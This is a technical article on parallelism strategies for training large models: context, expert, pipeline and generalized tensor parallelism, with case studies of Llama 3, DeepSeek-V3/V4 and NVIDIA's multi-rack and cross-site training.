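The ring's traffic doesn't shrink as c grows. But in many models several query heads share one key-value head, so the ring moves less data than the all-to-all when c is small. With 64 query heads and eight key-value heads, the all-to-all moves less data only when c exceeds 16. In models that expand keys and values separately for every head, as DeepSeek's do, the threshold is 2. The all-to-all can't use more GPUs than there are heads to distribute. With 64 heads split between two tensor-parallel GPUs, c can be at most 32.

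With either method, communication grows linearly with sequence length, while the computation for full attention grows quadratically. Context parallelism therefore works best on long sequences, and short ones rarely need it.

### Llama 3 405B

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, give two layouts, both for batches of 16 million tokens:

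| Sequence length | t | c | p | d | Sequences per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 2,048 |
| 131,072 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 128 |

In the first layout, each of the 128 pipelines processes 16 sequences. If Meta had kept this layout for the long sequences, each pipeline would have had only one sequence to process, and without interleaving, its 16 stages would have been idle 15 times as long as they worked. Raising t beyond eight would have sent tensor-parallel traffic between servers. Meta instead reduced data parallelism and added context parallelism, so that 16 GPUs share each long sequence. Each pipeline again processes 16 sequences, and each GPU again holds 8,192 tokens of a sequence.

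Chu and colleagues also considered ZeRO-3 with tensor parallelism but without pipeline parallelism. Gathering a 16-bit weight moves two bytes, and the forward pass uses the weight for two operations per token. With 8,192 tokens, the forward pass performs 8,192 operations per byte gathered. An H100 can perform about 19,800 operations in the time its 50-gigabyte-per-second network connection takes to deliver a byte, so gathering the weights would have taken more than twice as long as computing with them.

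The forms of parallelism are nested in the order tensor, context, pipeline, data, from the fastest links to the slowest. Tensor parallelism comes first because it communicates most often, and data parallelism comes last because it communicates only once per step. Context parallelism communicates once per layer, and the GPUs have to wait for the data. It sends about as much data as pipeline parallelism, but all 16 GPUs in a group must take part, whereas a pipeline message involves only two. Because tensor parallelism already uses all eight GPUs in a server, each context-parallel group spans 16 servers.

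For Llama 3, Meta had each GPU gather all the keys and values before computing attention, instead of using the ring or the all-to-all. This makes it easier to apply a document mask, which stops tokens from attending to other documents packed into the same sequence. Llama 3 has few key-value heads, so there is little data to gather. On four GPUs, this method matched or beat a ring implementation, with an advantage of up to 13.5% on short sequences. Above 64,000 tokens, both ran at more than 95% of the efficiency of attention on a single GPU.

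The tokens also need to be divided so that each GPU gets a similar amount of work, because later tokens attend to more predecessors. Chu and colleagues cut each sequence into 2c chunks, where c is the number of GPUs sharing it, and give each GPU an early chunk and a late one. With c = 2, the four chunks require work in the ratio 1:3:5:7. One GPU takes the first and last chunks and the other takes the middle two, so each does eight units of work.

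Throughput was 400 teraFLOP/s per GPU with the shorter sequences and 380 with the longer ones, or about 40% and 38% of the H100's peak of 989. These percentages are effectively the MFU because Meta avoided activation recomputation. Removing one layer each from the first and last pipeline stages, which left the model with 126 layers, helped make this possible. In a scaled-down test, balancing the stages this way raised throughput by 6.5%, and by 17.5% when it made recomputation unnecessary.

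Chu and colleagues recommend that future hardware have more memory per GPU. In tests on about 2,000 GPUs, reducing t from eight to four raised throughput by about 10%, but a lower t requires more memory. They also recommend less bandwidth at the upper levels of the network, where traffic is lighter, than at the lower ones, and predictable clock speeds, since one slow GPU delays all the others.

Sequences have kept growing. In 2026, NVIDIA ran a two-trillion-parameter model on sequences of up to a million tokens with 512 GPUs, according to Fan, Narayanan and colleagues. DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, also trained on sequences of up to a million tokens. It merges the keys and values of every four or every 128 tokens, depending on the layer, so the GPUs have less to exchange. Because a group of tokens can straddle the boundary between two GPUs, each GPU first passes its last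 few uncompressed entries to the next. The GPUs then compress their own entries and share the results in an all-gather (DeepSeek-AI, 2026).

### Uneven sequence lengths

Real training data mixes a few very long documents with many short ones. In Llama 3's long-sequence training, the slowest GPU spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest because attention work differed between GPUs. Context-parallel communication took 7.6% of the total time, and about two thirds of that was spent waiting for the slowest GPU in the group. Overlapping communication with computation, as ring-based methods do, could therefore have saved at most 2.6% of the total time.

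The problem was much worse in a training job at Tencent that Fan, Liu and colleagues studied, with sequences of up to 256,000 tokens on more than 11,000 GPUs. The job used a feature of NVIDIA's Megatron Core software that gives each sequence its own context-parallel degree, just high enough for the sequence to fit in memory. Memory use grows in proportion to sequence length, but attention work grows with the square of the length. If one GPU holds 1/32 of a 256K-token sequence and another holds four 2K-token documents, both have 8K tokens, but the first has 128 times as much attention work.

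As a result, the slowest microbatch took more than five times as long as the fastest. GPUs were idle in the pipeline for 46% of each iteration; equal microbatches would have reduced this to about 10%. Waiting between data-parallel copies lengthened each iteration by another 8 to 13%.

HyDra, the remedy that Fan, Liu and colleagues built, sets the degree of parallelism by attention work as well as memory. If a 256K-token sequence gets 256 GPUs, a 64K-token sequence needs 16 for equal work per GPU, even if it would fit on eight. Degrees as high as 256 exceed the number of attention heads, so HyDra runs all-to-alls within groups of GPUs and connects the groups in a ring. With 64 heads and 256 GPUs, the ring connects only four groups.

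In a production job on 2,048 GPUs, HyDra reduced the pipeline's idle share from 36% to 14%. Average throughput was 1.25 times that of Megatron Core's method and 1.59 times that of a fixed degree. Training loss stayed within 0.001 of a fixed-degree run for about 8,000 iterations. On 512 GPUs, Megatron Core's method was slightly slower than a fixed degree at 256K tokens, so adjusting the degree to each sequence doesn't help reliably unless it also balances the computation.

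### Expert parallelism

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the MLP in most layers with many smaller MLPs, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its weights and optimizer state need as much memory as those of a dense model of the same size, but processing a token takes about 18 times less arithmetic.

The original three methods divide such a model poorly. Tensor parallelism would cut small matrices into even smaller ones, a pipeline alone would need a great many stages, and plain data parallelism would store every expert on every GPU. Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and places different experts on different GPUs. In one of DeepSeek-V3's MoE layers, with 256 experts spread over 64 GPUs, a token goes through four steps:

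1. Route: a small matrix turns the token's vector of 7,168 numbers into a score for each expert, and the router picks eight experts.
2. Dispatch: an all-to-all sends the vector to the GPUs that hold those experts.
3. Compute: each GPU runs its four experts on the tokens it has received from all 64 GPUs.
4. Combine: a second all-to-all returns the results, and the token's original GPU adds them up, weighted by the scores.

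If each GPU starts with T tokens and each token goes to K experts, a GPU sends about T × K × h × (E − 1)/E numbers in each all-to-all, where E is the expert-parallel degree. For 4,096 tokens, that is 231 million numbers, or 462 megabytes in 16-bit precision, which takes about 9 milliseconds to send at 50 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA measured 9.2 milliseconds for a dispatch with these dimensions on H100 servers, and 4.6 milliseconds with software that avoids sending duplicate copies of a token between servers. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, each with two all-to-alls in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

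The communication volume hardly changes as E grows, because a token goes to at most K GPUs. In tensor parallelism, by contrast, every GPU in the group needs the activations of all the group's tokens. Expert-parallel groups can therefore be much larger than tensor-parallel ones.

But there is little computation to overlap with the traffic. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, sending a token to one expert and back takes 3h bytes, where h is the hidden size, with 8-bit numbers on the way out and 16-bit numbers back. An expert of width w performs 6hw operations on the token, or 2w operations per byte. DeepSeek-V3's experts are 2,048 wide, so they perform 4,096 operations per byte. An H100 at full speed could perform nearly five times as many in the time its network connection takes to send a byte. Narrower experts make it even harder to keep the GPUs busy. NVIDIA found that unoptimized all-to-alls can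 take up to 60% of training time.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 and V4

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 H800 GPUs in servers of eight. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used 16 pipeline stages, an expert-parallel degree of 64 across eight servers, and ZeRO stage 1, but no tensor parallelism. Each pipeline stage therefore had 128 GPUs, which held 128 copies of the stage's attention weights but only two full sets of its experts.

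Two measures reduced the communication overhead of the all-to-alls. First, the router could send each token to at most four servers. A token crossed the slower network once per server, and the fast links inside the server then carried it to the right GPUs.

The second was a new pipeline schedule called DualPipe. Communication took about as long as computation, so DeepSeek's engineers paired the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so that one computes while the other communicates. DualPipe feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends and, as in the zero-bubble schedules, computes the gradients for inputs and for weights in separate steps.

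The idle time depends on F, B and W, the times for a forward pass, a full backward pass and its weight-gradient part, and on F&B, the time for an overlapped pair. The fourth column below assumes 16 stages, F = W = 1, B = 2 and F&B = 3:

| Schedule | Idle time per GPU | Copies of the weights | Idle units | Peak microbatches in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (p − 1)(F + B) | 1 | 45 | 16 |
| Zero-bubble (ZB-H1 type) | (p − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 1 | 15 | 16 |
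| DualPipe | (p/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 2 | 14 | 17 |

On these assumptions, which ignore communication, DualPipe has only slightly less idle time than the zero-bubble schedule. Its main advantage must be that it overlaps communication with computation. If the two take equally long, overlapping them completely nearly halves the time for each microbatch.

This bidirectional schedule requires a second copy of the weights, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* considers acceptable because each GPU holds so few experts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that a later modification removes both the second direction and the second copy. NVIDIA's engineers got a similar overlap from an ordinary 1F1B schedule. When they trained DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, the overlap reduced the all-to-alls' share of the time from 30–40% to under 5%.

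For DeepSeek-V4, the company removed the limit on how many servers a token can reach and adapted DualPipe to handle heavier traffic between pipeline stages. It also merged the steps of the MoE layer into a single GPU program that divides the experts into small groups. While the GPU computes one group, it receives tokens for the next and sends results from the previous one. V4-Pro's experts are 50% wider than V3's, so the GPUs do more arithmetic per byte sent.

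### Parallel Folding

Attention and expert layers suit different parallelism layouts. Attention benefits from tensor and context parallelism because its matrices are large and it depends on the whole sequence. Experts process each token separately, so they gain nothing from context parallelism, and tensor parallelism makes them less efficient because their matrices are small.

Older software nevertheless used one layout for both and formed expert-parallel groups from the data-parallel copies, so the expert-parallel degree could not exceed d. In NVIDIA's example of 256 GPUs, with t = 4, c = 2, d = 8 and p = 4, this limits expert parallelism to 8, although each pipeline stage has 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 GPUs.

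Parallel Folding, a method in Megatron Core, lets the same 64 GPUs form different groups for attention and expert layers. The GPUs keep the 4 × 2 × 8 arrangement for attention and form one expert-parallel group of 64 for the experts. Only the pipeline stages have to be the same for both. Sequence and context parallelism make the change easy because each of the 64 GPUs already holds different tokens between the blocks.

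In a layer with 256 experts, the old rule would give each GPU a quarter of each of 32 experts, equivalent to eight whole ones. With folding, each GPU holds four whole experts, which halves the memory for expert weights and makes the matrices four times as wide.

Folding also lowers the minimum number of GPUs. A layout with c = 8 and an expert-parallel degree of eight needs at least 64 GPUs without folding and eight with it. Eight GPUs fit in one server, so both kinds of traffic stay inside it. A group of 64 would span eight such servers, but fits within one 72-GPU rack of 2026.

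## Fitting the layout to the network, and deciding whether to keep the pipeline

Some GPUs in a cluster are connected by faster links than others. NVIDIA calls its fastest links NVLink, and the GPUs they join form an NVLink domain. A domain was a server of eight GPUs in 2021 and can be a rack of 72 in 2026. In the racks Fan and colleagues used, each GPU had 900 GB/s of bandwidth inside its domain and a nominal 100 GB/s to the rest of the cluster.

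### The placement rule

Exchanges that computation has to wait for belong on the fastest links. Exchanges that are rare, or that can run during other computation, can use slower ones. The amount of data matters too, but a large exchange adds little delay if it can start early enough.

| Exchange | How often | Can the GPU compute meanwhile? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor-parallel activations | Every layer and microbatch | Hardly | Inside the domain |
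| Expert all-to-alls | Every MoE layer and microbatch | Only on other tokens or experts | Inside, if the domain is large enough |
| Context-parallel keys and values | Every attention layer and microbatch | Partly | Inside, if memory permits |
| Gathering of sharded weights | Every layer and microbatch | Yes, if it starts early | Inside for dense layers; experts' weights can cross |
| Pipeline activations | Every stage boundary and microbatch | Yes, on other microbatches | Between domains |
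| Gradients of the model copies | Once per step | Mostly | Between domains |

The trillion-parameter run of 2021 used servers with eight GPUs and eight network cards of 200 gigabits per second, so each GPU could send 25 GB/s to other servers. The estimate of 84 days for 450 billion tokens implies about 101 seconds per training step. Sending each GPU's 752 GB of tensor-parallel traffic between servers would have taken 30 seconds per step, or 45 with the all-reduces repeated during recomputation, and the GPUs would have spent most of that time waiting. At the same speed, the pipeline messages take about one second and the gradients half a second.

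A three-level fat tree with 850 switches connected the servers. A fat tree has more capacity toward the top, so distant servers can exchange data about as fast as neighbouring ones. Between two halves of the cluster, Narayanan and colleagues measured 892 GB/s for pipeline messages and 12.9 TB/s for gradient all-reduces. The network cards in one half could send 38.4 TB/s in total, so the all-reduces used about a third of that. Gradients move in a short burst that involves every GPU, and they needed the network's capacity far more than the pipeline messages did.

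Larger clusters would need still more levels of switches. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Silberstein, 2026) describes an alternative that runs several flatter networks side by side. This design reached 98% of the theoretical line rate, and latency rose by only 7% when a tenth of the links failed.

### DeepSeek-V3 on small and large domains

In March 2026, NVIDIA published its best layouts for DeepSeek-V3 on two generations of hardware, in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*:

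| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,024 | 256 |
| GPUs per NVLink domain | 8 | 72 |
| Tensor degree (attention only) | 2 | 1 |
| Pipeline degree | 8 | 4 |
| Expert degree | 64 | 64 |
| TeraFLOP/s per GPU | 368 | 1,048 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,412 | 4,020 |

On the H100s, an expert degree of 64 sends most expert traffic over the slower network between servers. This breaks NVIDIA's own guideline that the product of the tensor and expert degrees should fit in one domain. With an expert degree of eight, each GPU would have held 32 experts, instead of four, from every MoE layer in its stage. On the GB200s, expert traffic stays inside one rack. Those GPUs also have more memory, so the model needs fewer pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism.

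Throughput per GPU was 2.85 times as high on the GB200s, but most of that difference comes from the chip, whose peak is about 2.5 times an H100's in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Both runs used 8-bit numbers, so the number format explains little of the gap. Switching the GB200s to 16 bits lowered their throughput to 857 teraFLOP/s, still 2.3 times the H100s' 8-bit figure. The comparison is cleaner for another model, Qwen3-235B, which ran on 256 GPUs with 16-bit numbers on both systems. Its throughput per GPU was 750 teraFLOP/s on GB200s and 320 on H100s, again a factor of 2.3.

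If the GB200s had used the same fraction of their peak arithmetic speed as the H100s, DeepSeek-V3 would have run 2.5 times as fast. The links, memory, software and smaller number of GPUs together account for the remaining 13% or so. But that figure understates the effect of the links, because a chip that computes 2.5 times as fast on an unchanged network would spend a larger share of each step waiting. Faster links are therefore part of the reason the GB200s could use their extra speed.

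A profile of the training step shows whether a layout suits the network. NVIDIA's engineers warn that with eight-GPU domains, all-to-alls may take 30–50% of a step when expert groups span several servers. With the same expert degree inside a 72-GPU domain, the main delay often moves to the CPU, which can't launch work fast enough for the GPUs and leaves visible gaps between GPU programs. If a model fits only with full recomputation or very high parallel degrees, memory is the limit. Low GPU activity without communication or CPU delays usually means that the matrices are too small. For example, the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8×7B ran faster with an expert degree of eight and no tensor parallelism than with an expert degree of four and a tensor degree of two, because each expert's matrices stayed whole.

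NVIDIA's engineers first look for layouts that fit in memory, then choose the one with the least communication, then profile it. Fixing a bottleneck can force them to start over. For instance, overlapping all-to-alls with computation requires extra buffers, so the layout may no longer fit in memory.

### Generalized tensor parallelism

With large domains and more memory per GPU, the pipeline itself becomes optional. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, published a method called generalized tensor parallelism that can do without it. They start from the multiplication at the centre of most layers, activations times weights, and show that five existing methods differ only in which of the two they split and which they gather:

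| Method | GPUs split | GPUs gather before use |
|---|---|---|
| Data or context parallelism | Tokens | Nothing |
| Tensor parallelism | Weights | Nothing |
| Tensor with sequence parallelism | Weights | Activations |
| FSDP or ZeRO-3 | Tokens | Weights |
| Generalized tensor parallelism | Either or both | Either or both |

An engineer can make these choices separately for dense layers and experts. The weights also don't have to be spread over all the GPUs. In most of the tests, 64 GPUs in one rack together held a complete set of dense weights and gathered each matrix over NVLink before using it. Each rack had its own copy of the set, as in ordinary data parallelism.

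How far to split the weights without gathering them, as in ordinary tensor parallelism, depends on the width of the layer and the number of tokens. Fan and colleagues derive the degree that minimizes communication time:

t* = √(1.2 × (h′/s) × (B_t/B_c))

Here h′ is the inner width of the MLP or expert, s is the number of tokens per GPU, and B_t and B_c are the link speeds for activations and weights. In the trillion-parameter model of 2021, h′ was 102,400 and eight GPUs shared a sequence of 2,048 tokens, so s was 256. With equal link speeds, t* is about 22, which is more GPUs than a server could hold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts have a width of only 3,072. With 8,192 tokens per GPU, t* is 0.67, so tensor parallelism isn't worth using. These values are only a rough guide because the formula assumes a single microbatch per step and ignores overlap. They still show why a tensor degree of eight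 made sense for the older model and a degree of one makes sense for the newer one.

### Hiding the weight gathers

Gathering weights for every microbatch slows training unless the GPUs can compute at the same time. Existing FSDP software often gathers a whole transformer block's weights at once, so the block's first multiplication waits for weights that only later ones need. Fan and colleagues schedule the gathers for each multiplication separately. They start gathering experts' weights a full MoE layer ahead, because those weights may have to come from other racks. They also gather all the local experts' weights for one multiplication together, which avoids the delay of starting many small transfers. Without these three measures, throughput fell by 19.8% on a shortened DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 5.9% on a shortened version of NVIDIA's internal two-trillion-parameter model.

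Whether a gather can be hidden depends on how many tokens each expert receives. Multiplying s_e tokens by a matrix of h × h′ weights takes 2 × s_e × h × h′ operations. If the GPUs divide the matrix r_e ways and store each weight in b bytes, each GPU has to receive (1 − 1/r_e) × b × h × h′ bytes. The size of the matrix cancels out:

computing time / gathering time = (2 × s_e × B) / (b × (1 − 1/r_e) × F)

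B is the link speed and F the speed the GPU actually reaches. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each token goes to six of 384 experts. If 64 GPUs each process 8,192 tokens, an expert receives 64 × 8,192 × 6/384 = 8,192 tokens on average. With four-way splitting, one byte per weight and an assumed speed of 2 petaFLOP/s, the ratios are:

- 100 GB/s links between racks: (2 × 8,192 × 10¹¹) / (0.75 × 2 × 10¹⁵) = 1.1
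- 900 GB/s links inside a rack: 9.8

Between racks, the multiplication takes barely longer than the gather, so any delay is likely to leave the GPU idle. Starting the gather a full layer ahead allows more slack, because attention and other work can also overlap the transfer. Halving the microbatch would halve the ratio of multiplication time to gather time, to 0.55. Processing more microbatches per step wouldn't help, because each one repeats the gathers.

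### The comparison with a pipeline

Fan and colleagues compared their method, generalized tensor parallelism, with 3D parallelism on a DeepSeek-V4-Pro cut from 61 layers to 30, using 256 to 1,024 GPUs. The 3D baseline had four pipeline stages with four chunks each, an expert-parallel degree of 64 and no tensor parallelism. Their method achieved 1.27 to 1.31 times the baseline's throughput but used 29 to 48% more memory per GPU.

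The result depends heavily on the microbatch size, as these figures for 256 GPUs and 1,024 sequences show:

| Method | Sequences per microbatch | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D parallelism | 1 | 743 | 191 GB |
| 3D parallelism | 2 | 698 | 285 GB |
| Generalized tensor parallelism | 1 | 601 | 169 GB |
| Generalized tensor parallelism | 2 | 944 | 247 GB |

With one sequence per microbatch, the new method was 19% slower than the pipeline. It was faster only with two, which gave it enough computation to hide the gathers. Doubling the microbatch size also slowed the pipeline by halving the number of microbatches. On GPUs with too little memory for the larger microbatch, the pipeline would probably have been faster.

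The pipeline's main problem was uneven stages. With 16 microbatches and perfectly balanced stages, the bubble would have been (1/4) × 3/16 = 4.7% of useful time, or 4.5% of total time. Instead, the first stage spent 29% of the step on pipeline transfers and waiting. The last stage had 20% more computation than the average, and because every stage has to wait for the slowest, this alone would leave a stage with average work idle for about 17% of the time. With the new method, gathers and gradient exchanges held up computation for 8% and 5% of the step, but the step was still 20% shorter.

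Larger batches helped the pipeline, cutting the new method's lead over it from 26% to 16% as the batch grew from about 1,000 to 8,000 sequences. The remaining gap comes from the imbalance, which a larger batch can't fix.

A better-balanced pipeline might have closed more of the gap. The shortened model has seven or eight layers per stage, so moving one layer shifts an eighth or more of a stage's work, compared with about a fifteenth for the full model on the same four stages. NVIDIA's software also allows uneven divisions. In one layout for DeepSeek-V3 on 16 stages with two chunks each, the first GPU has five layers, including three dense ones that need less computation. The last GPU has two layers and the error calculation, and most of the others have four layers.

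NVIDIA also designed both sides of the comparison, adapting its own recipe for the baseline. Compared with PyTorch's FSDP, which was developed outside NVIDIA, the method raised throughput by only 4% and used 16% less memory on a shortened DeepSeek-V3. Most of the speed tests used randomly initialized models and forced the router to spread tokens evenly. The method does seem to leave learning unchanged. Over about a trillion tokens, a 31.6-billion-parameter model's average validation loss was within 0.16% of a 3D-parallel run's.

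Fan and colleagues recommend keeping a pipeline when the batch is large enough to make the bubble small and the stages can be balanced, or when the GPUs can't hide the weight gathers, as with slow links or few tokens per expert. Generalized tensor parallelism alone is preferable when each microbatch has plenty of computation or when activations take up most of the memory. Adding pipeline stages doesn't reduce activation memory on the first stage, because that stage then has more microbatches in progress. The two methods can also be combined.

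### 13 exaFLOP/s without a pipeline

The largest run trained NVIDIA's full two-trillion-parameter model, which uses 130 billion parameters for each token, on 12,288 GB300 GPUs. Each GPU processed one sequence of 8,192 tokens per step. Each expert group consisted of 64 GPUs in one rack, and eight groups split the expert weights between them. A complete set of experts therefore occupied 512 GPUs, as many as one copy of the trillion-parameter model did in 2021.

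Throughput was 1,060 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 13.0 exaFLOP/s in total. Throughput per GPU fell by only 2% when the cluster grew from 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs and the batch grew with it. With the batch fixed at 12,288 sequences, it fell by 8% when the cluster doubled from 6,144 GPUs, because each GPU had half as much work between gradient exchanges.

The 13.0 exaFLOP/s figure excludes recomputation. Excluding it from the 2021 figure too reduces 502 petaFLOP/s to about 0.38 exaFLOP/s, so total throughput rose by a factor of 35 with four times as many GPUs. However, the share of peak throughput fell from 39% of the 16-bit peak in 2021 to roughly 21% of the GB300's dense 8-bit peak, which is about 5 petaFLOP/s per GPU. Low-precision arithmetic has sped up more than the rest of the system, and some operations, including attention, still run in 16 bits.

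The difference in training speed is much greater than the difference in arithmetic throughput because the model uses only 130 billion parameters per token. At six operations per parameter, the cluster processes about 16 million tokens per second. At that rate, the 450 billion tokens assumed in 2021 would take about eight hours instead of 84 days.

### Training across sites

Shilov (2026) reports that power and cooling limits are pushing AI clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers. Li, Yu and Wu (2026) also say that keeping the largest training jobs in one building, or even one region, is increasingly impractical. In testbed experiments and simulations, they trained models up to 65% faster than with a production configuration, so existing setups may have a lot of room for improvement.

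Some systems already span sites. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 kilometres apart into one logical cluster over 12 strands of optical fibre. According to *multicluster training*, Google trained Gemini across several sites, with several clusters at each. It grouped its chips into units of 4,096, split the model within each unit and used data parallelism between units. NVIDIA has proposed changes to its communication library to account for connections between data centers.

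Light needs only about 0.4 milliseconds to travel 83 kilometres through fibre, so at that distance the capacity of the connection is a bigger obstacle than the delay. Tensor and expert parallelism are poor candidates because they send so much data in every layer. That leaves two practical ways to divide a job between sites. Each site can hold complete copies of the model and exchange gradients, or the sites can hold different pipeline stages and exchange activations. The following estimates assume two sites, gradients summed within each site first, and a single pipeline boundary between them:

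| | Trillion-parameter model, 2021 | Two-trillion-parameter model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 6.3 million | 101 million |
| Time per step | 101 s | about 6 s |
| Gradients, each way | 4.0 TB (32-bit) | 4.0 TB (16-bit) |
| Average rate for gradients | 40 GB/s | about 670 GB/s |
| Activations, each way | 0.32 TB | 0.62 TB |
| Average rate for activations | 3 GB/s | about 100 GB/s |

The gradient exchange is about as large for both models, but the newer cluster must complete it every six seconds, which takes more than 5 terabits per second in each direction. A larger batch would make the exchange less frequent. Splitting the pipeline between the sites would reduce the traffic by a factor of six or more, which is a reason to keep a pipeline even where generalized tensor parallelism is faster within one site. But the newer run has only one sequence per GPU, so with two stages, each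 pipeline would have two microbatches and a bubble of 50%. Reducing the bubble to about 6% would require a batch eight times as large.
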